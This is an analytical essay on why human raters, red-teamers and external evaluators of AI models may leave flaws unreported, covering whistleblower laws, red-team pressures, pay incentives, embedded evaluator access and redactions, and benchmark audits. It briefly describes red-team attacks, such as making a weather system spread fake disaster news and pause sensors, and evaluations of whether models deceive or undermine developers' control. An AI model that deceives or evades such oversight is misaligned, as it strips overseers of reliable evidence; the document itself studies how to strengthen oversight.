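*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes borrowing some practices from software security, where outside researchers routinely report weaknesses to the companies that can fix them. It recommends a standard form for reporting AI flaws, including details such as the system's version and the policy its behaviour seems to violate. It also asks developers to run reporting programmes that accept many kinds of flaws, and to promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith. Finally, it proposes shared infrastructure for passing a report on to everyone it affects, since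 models from different companies often have the same flaw.

A standard form might have made the GPT-4o reports less vague, and a broad programme would accept reports of dangerous medical answers as well as security holes. Many reports would be mistaken or duplicates, so developers would have to pay people to sort them for the programmes to lead to any changes.

For Carla, an outside channel is a poor substitute for one at work. She can report the warfarin error like anybody else if she finds it while using a public chatbot at home. But if the model is unreleased, her non-disclosure agreement may forbid her to tell an outsider, and a developer's promise to protect independent researchers might not cover her.

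### Whom whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people from dismissal and other retaliation, though some also require companies to provide a channel for reports. Whether these laws cover a rater depends on where she works, who employs her and what she reports.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher or red-teamer on a developer's staff could qualify. Carla works for a vendor and compares medical answers, so she almost certainly doesn't. Freelance red-teamers and employees of outside evaluation companies almost certainly don't either, however closely they work with the model.

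The employee must also reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report these concerns internally, and must give whoever reports one a monthly update on the investigation.

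A vendor's employee in California may have some protection under the state's general whistleblower law, but only if she reports something she reasonably believes is illegal, and a model's bad advice about painkillers may not be illegal.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, self-employed workers, and people who work under the supervision of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A vendor's rater can therefore qualify, as can an outside evaluator who learns of a breach through work. It also covers reports based on reasonable suspicion. Companies with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within about three months.

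The report has to concern a breach of the law, and a single wrong answer about warfarin probably isn't one. Evidence that a developer had hidden a serious incident from regulators would make a much stronger case. A rater in Nairobi or Manila might also find it hard to use European law against a local employer that had fired her.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect independent contractors as well as employees. It covers violations of federal law, security failures that could let someone steal AI technology, and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Under that wording, Carla would have a better case if she had already reported the warfarin error, the developer had done nothing, and she could show that the model was still giving patients the same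 advice.

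## Pressures on red-teamers and safety evaluators

Reporting an error slows Carla down in her job of rating answers, but the company pays red-teamers to make a model fail and report the failures. When red-teamers leave a failure out of a report, the most likely reason is a limit on what they may look for, how far they may pursue it, or what they may publish.

Suppose Farah is red-teaming a health chatbot shortly before its launch. She gets it to say, wrongly, that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, but she leaves this out of her report because her manager has hinted that the launch can't be delayed again. If her instructions had told her to test only for hate speech, she would never have asked about warfarin and would have had no finding to withhold.

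In both cases, the developer gets a report that doesn't mention warfarin. Only the first involves someone staying silent, but a manager who doesn't want to hear bad news will find the second easier to arrange, because nobody has to hide anything.

### Interviews with red-teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Eight worked for technology companies and two for firms that test other companies' systems. Five were university researchers, and two worked on government projects.

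Eleven of them described testing that began only once the software was finished, and four described testing just before release. A flaw in a model's basic design might take a few weeks to fix early on, but fixing it just before a launch can delay the whole product, and the red team gets the blame.

One interviewee, who worked for an outside firm, said the boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that they should "let the blue team win" to avoid trouble later. The blue team, the engineers who defend the system, usually outnumbered the red team. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

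A red-teamer at another outside firm helped test weather prediction software. When the team made the system produce fake disaster news, the leaders thought it might be good for promotion on social media. But the team also found a way to pause weather sensors linked to the system, and the engineers could not fix the flaw. The leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

These leaders already knew about the flaw, so the red team hadn't withheld it from them. The order to stop prevented the team from finding anything else. If the sensors were in live use, stopping may have been the responsible decision, though the interviewee thought the leaders simply wanted the blue team to win.

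The hint to the first red-teamer is harder to classify. Someone who takes such a hint might leave failures out of the report or try less hard to find them, and Ren and colleagues don't report which happened. Nobody they quote describes finding a failure and then leaving it out. People may be reluctant to admit that to a researcher, but the study gives much stronger evidence that red-teamers didn't look for some failures than that they withheld any they found.

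An outside standard can give the red team more leverage. A tester of an app for trying on clothes and make-up said the early results didn't meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under a lot of pressure. A running joke at the company was that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides, but the director presumably couldn't overrule Apple.

### Keyword lists

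Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed could look only for failures that somebody had already listed. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor public opinion online. The red team then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of the terms.

At a social media company, four people checked a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each had a different list of keywords, and they discussed only those words.

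A list of banned words makes testing quick and consistent, and it suits a company whose main worry is a regulator with the same list. But it doesn't test whether a statement is true. A true sentence fails if it contains a banned word, while the false claim "ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" passes because it contains none. A red-teamer who noticed the mistake could still mention it, but she would have to go beyond her instructions.

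An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company was content to come second to last in its industry on AI safety, because regulators would probably leave it alone. A company with that goal has little reason to look for failures that regulators haven't asked about.

Instructions can also exclude known failures. The expert with the government's list said a manager told the red team to use its imagination, because engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. That is a sensible way to find new problems, as long as somebody checks that the engineers have fixed the old ones.

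Red-teamers can also narrow their search without pressure from above. One university researcher said that people who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults in that process and become less creative. Hiring outsiders would help with this, but not with pressure from a boss who wants the blue team to win. Both red-teamers who described that pressure worked for outside firms, which depend on keeping their clients happy.

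### What 17 interviews can show

These interviews are good evidence that such pressures exist and of how they work, but not of how common they are. Even if the 17 interviewees had been a random sample, two accounts of pressure to let the blue team win would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 36%.

The sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited people through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked them to suggest others, who may well have had similar jobs and opinions. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The accounts are also one-sided, because the managers who gave the hints and orders had no chance to explain them.

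It's also unclear how far the results apply outside China. Long lists of politically sensitive terms reflect Chinese regulation, and a red team in California is unlikely to get one. Late testing and unwelcome findings seem less specific to China. OpenAI's testers also raised concerns about a GPT-4o update close to its launch in 2025, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

Good evidence from elsewhere is scarce. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that outside researchers have little opportunity to study commercial red teams, and that companies have little incentive to reveal much about them. Their essay comes from Microsoft Research but doesn't draw on internal Microsoft information.

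Red-teamers might hold back because of how they are employed or rewarded. Employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, or to raise concerns in public without breaching a non-disclosure agreement. Outside experts often get prestige, free use of the model or a chance of a job instead of money. Those who hope to be invited back have some reason to be agreeable, although finding no problems may also keep them from being invited back.

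### Payment by result

Paying red-teamers only when they find a failure is one way to make them report failures. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers had to stay on a task until the AI "broke", and that anyone who hadn't broken it within two hours was paid nothing.

This is one person's account, and the study doesn't show how many projects have such a rule. But the incentives are easy to work out. Suppose Farah would earn $40 for a two-hour task, close to the median rate for independent contractors in the survey. She can look for one of three failures, and the chances below are invented:

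| Failure she looks for | Chance of finding it in two hours | Expected pay if only success pays | Pay by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insult in reply to a provocative prompt | 90% | $36 | $40 |
| A made-up medical source | 60% | $24 | $40 |
| Dangerous advice that appears only late in a long conversation | 15% | $6 | $40 |

If Farah is paid by result, she earns six times as much by looking for insults as by looking for dangerous advice. Hourly pay would let her look for whatever seems most important.

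The rule works well for failures that are quick to find and easy to recognise. Farah has every reason to report such a failure as soon as she finds it, and she may even report too much. Suppose a successful claim earns her $40, writing it up takes $2 worth of effort, and a rejected claim does $5 worth of damage to her standing. By the formula for the reporting threshold, she then gains on average by submitting anything with more than about a 16% chance of acceptance. Her decision depends on whether the person checking the task will accept the claim, which isn't quite the same as whether the model has really failed.

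Failures that emerge slowly are much less likely to be reported. After 90 minutes, Farah may notice that the chatbot's advice about blood thinners is getting vaguer. Following this up might take another two hours, and she has 30 minutes left, so if she wants to be paid, she should drop it and try to get the chatbot to produce an insult.

Partial failures also go unreported. If the chatbot omits the warfarin warning in one answer out of ten, a checker who sees all ten might not accept that it "broke". Farah may not even submit an answer that is merely incomplete. Yet omissions at that rate could harm a lot of people if millions use the chatbot. Once the first failure has earned her the money, she also has no reason to look for a second unless the platform gives her another task.

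The rule can also hide how hard the model was to break. Suppose 100 red-teamers try and 30 succeed. If the platform keeps no record of the other 70 attempts, the developer receives 30 reports of model failures, just as it would if 30 people had tried a much weaker model and all succeeded. The developer loses the evidence of the model's resistance that the other 70 spent 140 hours producing.

Paying red-teamers for their time avoids most of this, but then someone can chat idly for two hours and still be paid. A reasonable compromise would be to pay for time, add a bonus for serious failures, and require a short note on what the red-teamer tried and anything that looked odd. The bonus should depend on how much harm a failure could do, because otherwise people will again look for the failures that are easiest to find.

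Someone other than the red-teamer should also decide what counts as a failure. In an early project that Gillespie and colleagues describe, Anthropic told several hundred crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" and had them judge whether the responses were harmful. Giving one person both jobs is convenient, but if red-teamers were paid by results, they would decide whether they had earned their pay.

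### How much time and access evaluators get

Developers also let outside organisations examine their most advanced models. These evaluators don't lose pay if a model behaves well, but they can't do the work unless the developer gives them access.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that this is too late to catch problems that arise while a company is using the model internally. Testing the model alone also can't show whether the company's own monitoring covers everything it should. Apollo does such tests and has an interest in getting more access, but its argument about timing holds anyway, because an evaluator who first sees a model the week before its release can't report what the model did a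 month earlier.

Two developers have since brought evaluators into their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, was getting access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR has six people there, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower publishing rights.

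In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors (topics listed in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). The first pilot with Transluce lasts six weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the organisation will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

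OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise but welcomes the project and the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

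An agreed scope, like Farah's instructions to test only for hate speech, leaves other problems outside the evaluators' task. Neither Apollo nor Transluce is there to look for bad advice about painkillers, for example, and six weeks may be too short to follow up something odd even within their subjects. But a scope also lets a small team examine one subject thoroughly, and a team with access to everything would still have to choose what to test.

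Apollo also has OpenAI's agreement that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo regards this right as essential, and the red-teamers with keyword lists don't seem to have had it. If a report lists the subjects the evaluators examined, readers won't mistake an unexamined subject for one where the evaluators found no problems.

### What evaluators may publish

Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its training and computing power. At OpenAI, the assessors publish independently, though the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

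A company's right to redact can greatly weaken the evidence in an evaluator's report even when the company can't change the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers.

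METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation without being able to check it, even if Anthropic had good reasons for every redaction. Readers at least know this, because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might have found the report a bit thin without realizing that evidence had been removed.

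Evaluators also hold back for reasons that aren't in any contract. The clearest account is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself. Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw without public notice, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.

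METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

Leaving out a claim you can't defend is ordinary good practice. But if METR would have accepted less evidence for a flattering claim, its reporting threshold was higher for bad news, and some of the omitted claims were doubted errors, like Ben's suspicion about the warfarin answer. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer disclosure standards. Few vendors would probably publish such a frank account of what their raters left out.

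In a published review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. So an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still criticise it, though that dependence may affect which criticisms the evaluator thinks are worth making.

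Money can create a similar dependence. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator paid from a shared fund can annoy one developer without risking its next contract. It would still need that developer's permission for access, unless a law or an industry agreement guaranteed it.

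### What employees may tell evaluators

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. An outsider with six weeks doesn't know which internal tests gave odd results, and the quickest way to find out is to ask the people who ran them.

Suppose a developer fires Grace, a safety researcher, because her messages to an outside evaluator broke its rules on sensitive information. Grace replies that talking to the evaluator was part of her job.

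Either of them could be right. A company can have legitimate rules about what its staff share with outsiders, even outsiders it has invited in, and safety researchers can break those rules. The company could also use such rules to get rid of people whose disclosures it disliked. To judge which happened, Grace's colleagues would have to see the messages and know how the developer had treated similar ones before.

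Even if the developer is right about the dismissal, a colleague who can't tell which part of Grace's conduct broke the rules may stop mentioning odd test results to evaluators. If she knows exactly what the rules permit her to report, the dismissal need not deter her from reporting it. Evaluators could check for this by privately asking staff whether they have held back a concern since Grace left.

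The protocol OpenAI published in November has a section on discussions between employees and assessors. Written rules would help most if they named the kinds of information staff may share without asking first. If employees need a manager's approval for each conversation, assessors will mostly hear what the manager is willing to share.

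## What audits of human-checked data find

A labelling audit measures how many errors people let through when they check data. Auditors recheck approved items with more time, more expertise or better tools, and count the errors. If pharmacists recheck 200 approved medical answers and find 30 wrong, the error rate is 15%.

The error rate in an audit is the share of approved items that are wrong, not the share of errors that raters missed. Suppose one project starts with 300 wrong answers in every thousand, and its raters remove half of them and no correct ones. Of the 850 answers they approve, 150 are wrong, or 18%. A second project starts with 100 wrong answers in every thousand. Its raters catch none of them, yet its error rate is only 10%, which makes it look better than the first.

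The rate also can't show whether raters missed an error or noticed it and didn't report it, because auditors only recheck the answer, not what the rater was thinking. The hospital audits had the same limitation. But the kinds of errors that got through and the instructions people worked under can make some explanations more likely than others.

### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions that AI companies use to compare their models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built it from questions that nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. The reviewers were checking other people's answers, not a model's, but like raters, they had to decide whether to accept a confident answer on a difficult subject.

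The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields. But the organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and told reviewers they didn't have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. Reviewers who doubted an answer could choose "Unsure".

In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used human reviewers and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published research. It concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

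The exam's makers replied in the version they published in Nature, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Counting every answer that even one expert disputed raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must disagree with an answer before it is counted.

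The dataset's makers had reasonable grounds for wanting several reviewers. Sometimes only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. Some answers came from contributors' own laboratory work, so a literature search couldn't confirm them. Some multiple-choice questions asked for the most plausible option, and outside reviewers had marked them down because no option was fully correct.

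Even so, the exam's makers estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the answers in the public set. The estimate came after two rounds of checks and some repairs. For these checks, which took place before the release, students from leading US universities solved samples of 200 questions in full (300, according to the preprint). After the release, Scale AI announced a bounty for reports of major errors, with the reward for each error going to the first person to report it.

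Part of the problem arose before any reviewer saw a question. The exam accepted a question only if leading AI models' answers didn't match the answer key, and correct answers don't match a mistaken key. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a mistaken key. If models match the key on 80% of the other 950, only 190 of those pass the filter. Nearly all of the 50 pass, so the share with a mistaken key rises from 5% to about 21%. The real filter was about as strict, with about 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts passing.

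Haste and difficulty explain most of the missed mistakes well. The questions were hard, the filter had left a higher share of mistakes in the set, and the instructions let reviewers skip the long checks that would have found them. Reviewers may also have noticed mistakes without reporting them, but this is a weaker explanation because they could choose "Unsure" if they had doubts.

The people who wrote the questions had more reason than the reviewers to keep quiet about errors. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. A contributor who saw several models agree on a different answer might have suspected his own was wrong, but he could have lost prize money by admitting it. There's no evidence that any contributor withheld an error.

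### A recheck of the whole exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used both experts and AI models to recheck all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanied a correct answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong answers.

Among the questions that didn't pass the first check, about half of the answers were fully valid, but more explanations were faulty than sound. This fits the five-minute instruction, because reviewers didn't have to verify explanations in full. But the auditors also had more categories of fault for explanations (ten, including unnecessary steps) than for answers (four).

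One of the errors shows how an expert could notice a problem and still let it pass. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the target would accept a proposal if the draft and target were the same model. The answer key's figure was below 100%, on the grounds that different chip operations produce slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues corrected it to exactly 100% because the question was about the method, not the hardware. A reviewer who knew the method might have expected 100%, read the remark about chips and decided that the question's author knew better.

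Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on questions where they had corrected a mistake in the question or answer. The models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher, on average, after the corrections. This suggests the corrections were good, but the auditors had used models' answers as evidence when looking for mistakes, so some corrections may have made the answer key match an error that models share. The team works at Alibaba, which makes some of the models it tested, though human experts made the final decision on each revision.

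### Programming tasks that developers approved

The exam's reviewers had several things to judge at once, but in 2024 OpenAI hired people specifically to find faults in SWE-bench, a programming test. In each task, a model gets a problem report from a real software project and changes the code to fix the problem. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check the fix. A task is unfair if the report leaves out something the tests require, or if the tests reject correct solutions.

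OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. They rated, from 0 to 3, how vague each task's description was and how unfair its tests were. A 2 or 3 meant the task was unusable. They could also report any other major fault in a text box. Three developers rated each task separately, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating, so one objection was enough to remove a task. NVIDIA's filter, by contrast, could discard a lone objector's rating.

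The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and chose 500 of the rest for a new version, SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 human-checked tasks, all of which the company's model o3 hadn't reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

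OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because they gave a strong model trouble, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full set, but the true share could be higher, since a model's success doesn't prove that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which the company took as a sign that the model's training data included details of the fixes.

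One faulty task asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests could pass only if the solution contained a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so correct solutions that named the function anything else failed.

A developer could have spotted this by comparing the tests with the description, but all three approved the task. They may have missed the problem, or noticed it and rated it 1, which counted as minor. OpenAI published the individual ratings, so a researcher with a list of the 82 faulty tasks could count how many received a 1. If many did, that would suggest developers often noticed a fault but underestimated it.

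Failure to report noticed faults seems unlikely to explain much here, because reporting faults was the developers' whole job. Approving a task probably didn't save them much writing either, since in an example OpenAI published, a developer wrote comments even on a task with nothing wrong. The developers weren't necessarily experts in each project's code, though they had time to study it. A test that is too strict is also hard to spot, because you have to imagine correct solutions other than the one in front of you.

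The developers still caught most of the faulty tasks. If all of the roughly 1,160 tasks they removed were faulty, they caught at most 93% of the faulty tasks that OpenAI has removed or now knows about. If only half were faulty, they caught at most 88%. Three people looking specifically for faults can therefore miss a noticeable share of them.

### Whether a direct question brings out more reports

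The 2024 campaign may suggest that people report faults when asked. Researchers had been using SWE-bench since 2023, and some had complained about it, but nothing indicated that two thirds of the tasks might be unusable until OpenAI asked developers about each one.

The comparison isn't fair, though. The original tasks came from public software projects, and nobody had paid a group of raters to approve them one at a time, so there is no earlier group whose failure to report problems can be compared with the 93 developers' reports. The developers had also passed a qualifying test and received detailed feedback.

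What people are asked to rate also affects what they notice. Someone rating the fairness of the tests will read them closely, while someone rating a model's solution may only look at whether it passed. Extra reports could therefore come from better checking rather than a greater willingness to report problems.

Some of the extra reports may also be false alarms. If three developers each wrongly object to 15% of fair tasks, independently of one another, at least one of them will object to about 39% of fair tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filtering was probably overzealous. That was reasonable for producing a cleaner test, but it makes 68.3% a poor estimate of how many tasks were faulty.

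A later audit has a similar limitation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test that the company had recommended as a replacement. Software flagged 286 of the test's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinion before seeing the software's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

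The engineers reported more faults than the agents did, so people can be very forthcoming when asked. But the engineers saw only tasks that the software had already flagged, which gave them good reason to expect faults.

A fairer test would randomly assign developers to three groups that rate models' solutions to the same tasks. The first group gets an ordinary comment box. The second gets the same box but, after submitting each rating, must also answer "Was anything wrong with the task?" without reopening the task. The third follows the same procedure but knows about the question from the start. If the second group reports more faults than the first before its members learn to expect the question, they had noticed faults and not mentioned them. Any further increase in the third group would probably come from looking harder.

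### Answers that raters called flawless

In an older OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to critique other models' answers. They ran it on many answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Whenever the model flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer using the critique.

In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

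The 24% covers only answers the model had objected to, so it doesn't mean that critiques made people four times as good at finding errors. If the model objected to a quarter of all answers, including every answer a second rater would have marked down anyway, the rate among them would be 24% even if the critiques didn't help the contractors find errors. The model would still be useful for choosing which answers to recheck. Some contractors may also have deferred to a mistaken critique, since the model sometimes invented problems.

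The first raters may have been hurried, missed the problem or had different standards. If their form required an explanation for a low score but not for a high one, choosing "flawless" may also have been the quickest way to finish. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

In the same study, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers reviewed it. The reviewers typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run the code and look things up. Both ChatGPT and the specially trained critic caught many more of the bugs than the reviewers did.

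Fifty minutes is much longer than most raters get, so a strict time limit doesn't explain the result. McAleese and colleagues attribute it mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as unfamiliar programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

The contractors may have written shorter reviews because they saw fewer problems, or because they left out problems that seemed too trivial or too uncertain. Their reviews contained far fewer quibbles and invented bugs than the models' did, as you would expect from people with a high reporting threshold. This is the best hint in these audits that people like Ben were leaving out their doubts, although reviewers who noticed fewer problems would also have written shorter reviews.

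### A test that could separate the causes

A developer could tell these explanations apart by planting errors and then asking raters privately what they had noticed:

1. Specialists with plenty of time choose answers they agree are correct, then copy some of them and insert one realistic error into each copy.
2. The vendor mixes these altered answers and some of the correct ones into raters' normal work, with the usual pay, instructions and timer. Each rater sees only one version of an answer.
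3. Right after a rater submits one of these answers, it disappears from the screen, and an outside researcher asks the private question suggested earlier, about how likely it is that something was wrong, and also asks what. The vendor sees only totals.
4. If the rater didn't identify the error, she gets the answer back with as much paid time as she wants.

With 100 planted errors, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

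| What the rater did | Errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the error during the task | 40 | None needed |
| Didn't report it, but was privately almost certain | 12 | Withheld |
| Didn't report it, but privately suspected something | 13 | Doubted |
| Suspected nothing, but found it with more time | 20 | Haste |
| Suspected nothing and couldn't find it even then | 15 | Difficulty or missing expertise |

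An ordinary audit would show only that 60 errors got through. This one also shows that in 25 cases raters noticed something but didn't report it, and that a longer time limit would probably help with 20 others. To find out why raters missed the last 15, the developer could give the same answers to a specialist under the normal time limit. If the specialist finds the errors, the raters lacked expertise; if not, the errors are hard for anyone to catch at that speed.

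Doubts about correct answers provide a baseline. If raters privately suspect something in five of every 100 correct answers, about five of the 13 doubted errors may reflect only general unease. Asking raters what was wrong also helps, because a rater can't easily describe an error she didn't see.

Raters will behave differently if they come to expect the private question, so the researcher should ask each person only a few times and compare their reports with those of raters who are never asked. The vendor also has to keep ratings of the planted errors out of the training data, because they would contaminate it.

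The test will probably underestimate how often raters stay silent out of fear. A rater who doesn't trust the promise of privacy may deny having noticed an error, then pretend to find it when she gets the answer back. Recording how long she takes would help, since someone who points to the error within seconds may have already noticed it.

The sample also has to be fairly large. If raters withhold 12% of 100 planted errors, the margin of error is about six percentage points. With 1,000 planted errors, it falls to about two, or somewhat more if a few raters account for most of the withheld errors.

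Researchers have run parts of this test on people who check AI output. McAleese and colleagues planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and Beck and colleagues planted errors in figures they attributed to an AI, but both counted only what people reported. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators how confident they were, but as part of the paid judgement rather than privately afterwards. A developer may have run the whole test on its own raters without publishing the results.

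## How missing reports distort training and evaluation

AI companies train and compare models using the judgements that raters record. If raters report some kinds of error less often than others, those records will make some bad answers look good, and hiring more raters won't help if they all leave out the same kinds. Someone who doubts that this silence weakens oversight could reply that companies don't rely on ratings that heavily, that missing reports average out, or that other checks catch the errors raters don't report.

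### The error rate a developer sees

Suppose a model gets 80 of 1,000 answers wrong, an error rate of 8%. If raters notice 60% of the errors (48) and report half of those (24), the developer sees an error rate of only 2.4%.

Suppose a new version of a model is more fluent than the old one but makes just as many errors, 80 in 1,000 responses. Raters notice only 32 of them (40%) and report 16, so the developer sees an error rate of 1.6%. The old version's reported rate was 2.4%, so the new version appears to make a third fewer errors.

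The new version could even be worse. If 12% of its answers were wrong, raters would notice 48 errors in 1,000 answers and report 24, so the developer would again see a reported error rate of 2.4%.

The observed error rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of errors that raters notice and the share of noticed errors that they report. If both shares stay the same from one model to the next, the observed rates are too low but still show which model makes fewer errors. But persuasive wrong answers are harder to notice, and people report less when they have less time or a longer form to fill in. A developer that changes the form and the model at the same time may credit the model with an improvement that came from the form.

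A developer could correct for missing reports if it knew what share of errors raters both notice and report. Here that share is 0.3, so dividing the reported rate of 2.4% by 0.3 gives the true rate of 8%. One way to estimate the share is to seed known errors and count how many of them raters report.

### How much the ratings count

Google told Bansal that raters' scores are "one of many aggregated data points" for measuring its systems and don't directly affect its models (reproduced in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*). If so, a distorted score does less damage. For example, if Google took a simple average of five measures, one of them the raters' error rate, a mistake of 0.8 points in that rate would move the average by 0.16 points. That would matter only when comparing two versions with nearly equal averages.

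The other four measures help only if they don't have the same fault. Users' clicks can also favour fluent, agreeable answers, and an automated test may not cover the error. If all five measures overrate the fluent model by the same amount, their average does too. In its statement, Google didn't name the other measures or give their weights.

Google's defence also doesn't apply to companies that train directly on ratings. NVIDIA built its comparison dataset for that purpose, and OpenAI includes human comparisons among its reward signals.

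### Which reports go missing

Some kinds of error go unreported more often than others, so the developer sees errors in the wrong proportions as well as too few of them. In the emissions experiment, participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like slips and 31% of those that required knowing the rules to spot. If the AI had made equal numbers of both, 73% of the correct flags would have concerned slips, and a developer might have spent its time fixing those.

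Machine suggestions probably strengthen the pattern. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which errors were more systematic in labels that a machine suggested and people reviewed than in labels people produced unaided.

Working conditions can also push many raters in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that independent changes in raters' moods average out as a developer collects more labels, but a lasting shift in one direction does not, even if the raters never influence each other. For example, if a vendor halves everyone's timer, averaging a thousand ratings gives a precise measure of what raters choose when hurried. The paper proposes a hypothesis without new data, and it mainly covers stress rather than raters' failure to report errors.

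Some failures to report errors are surely random. A rater who gets tired at the end of a shift will leave unreported whichever errors happen to come up then. The effect on training depends on how many of the failures are random.

### What a reward model learns from silence

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts people's choices between answers A and B from the gap between their scores, *a* and *b*. Training works backwards from the choices to the scores. If a share p of raters choose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is

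a − b = ln(p / (1 − p))

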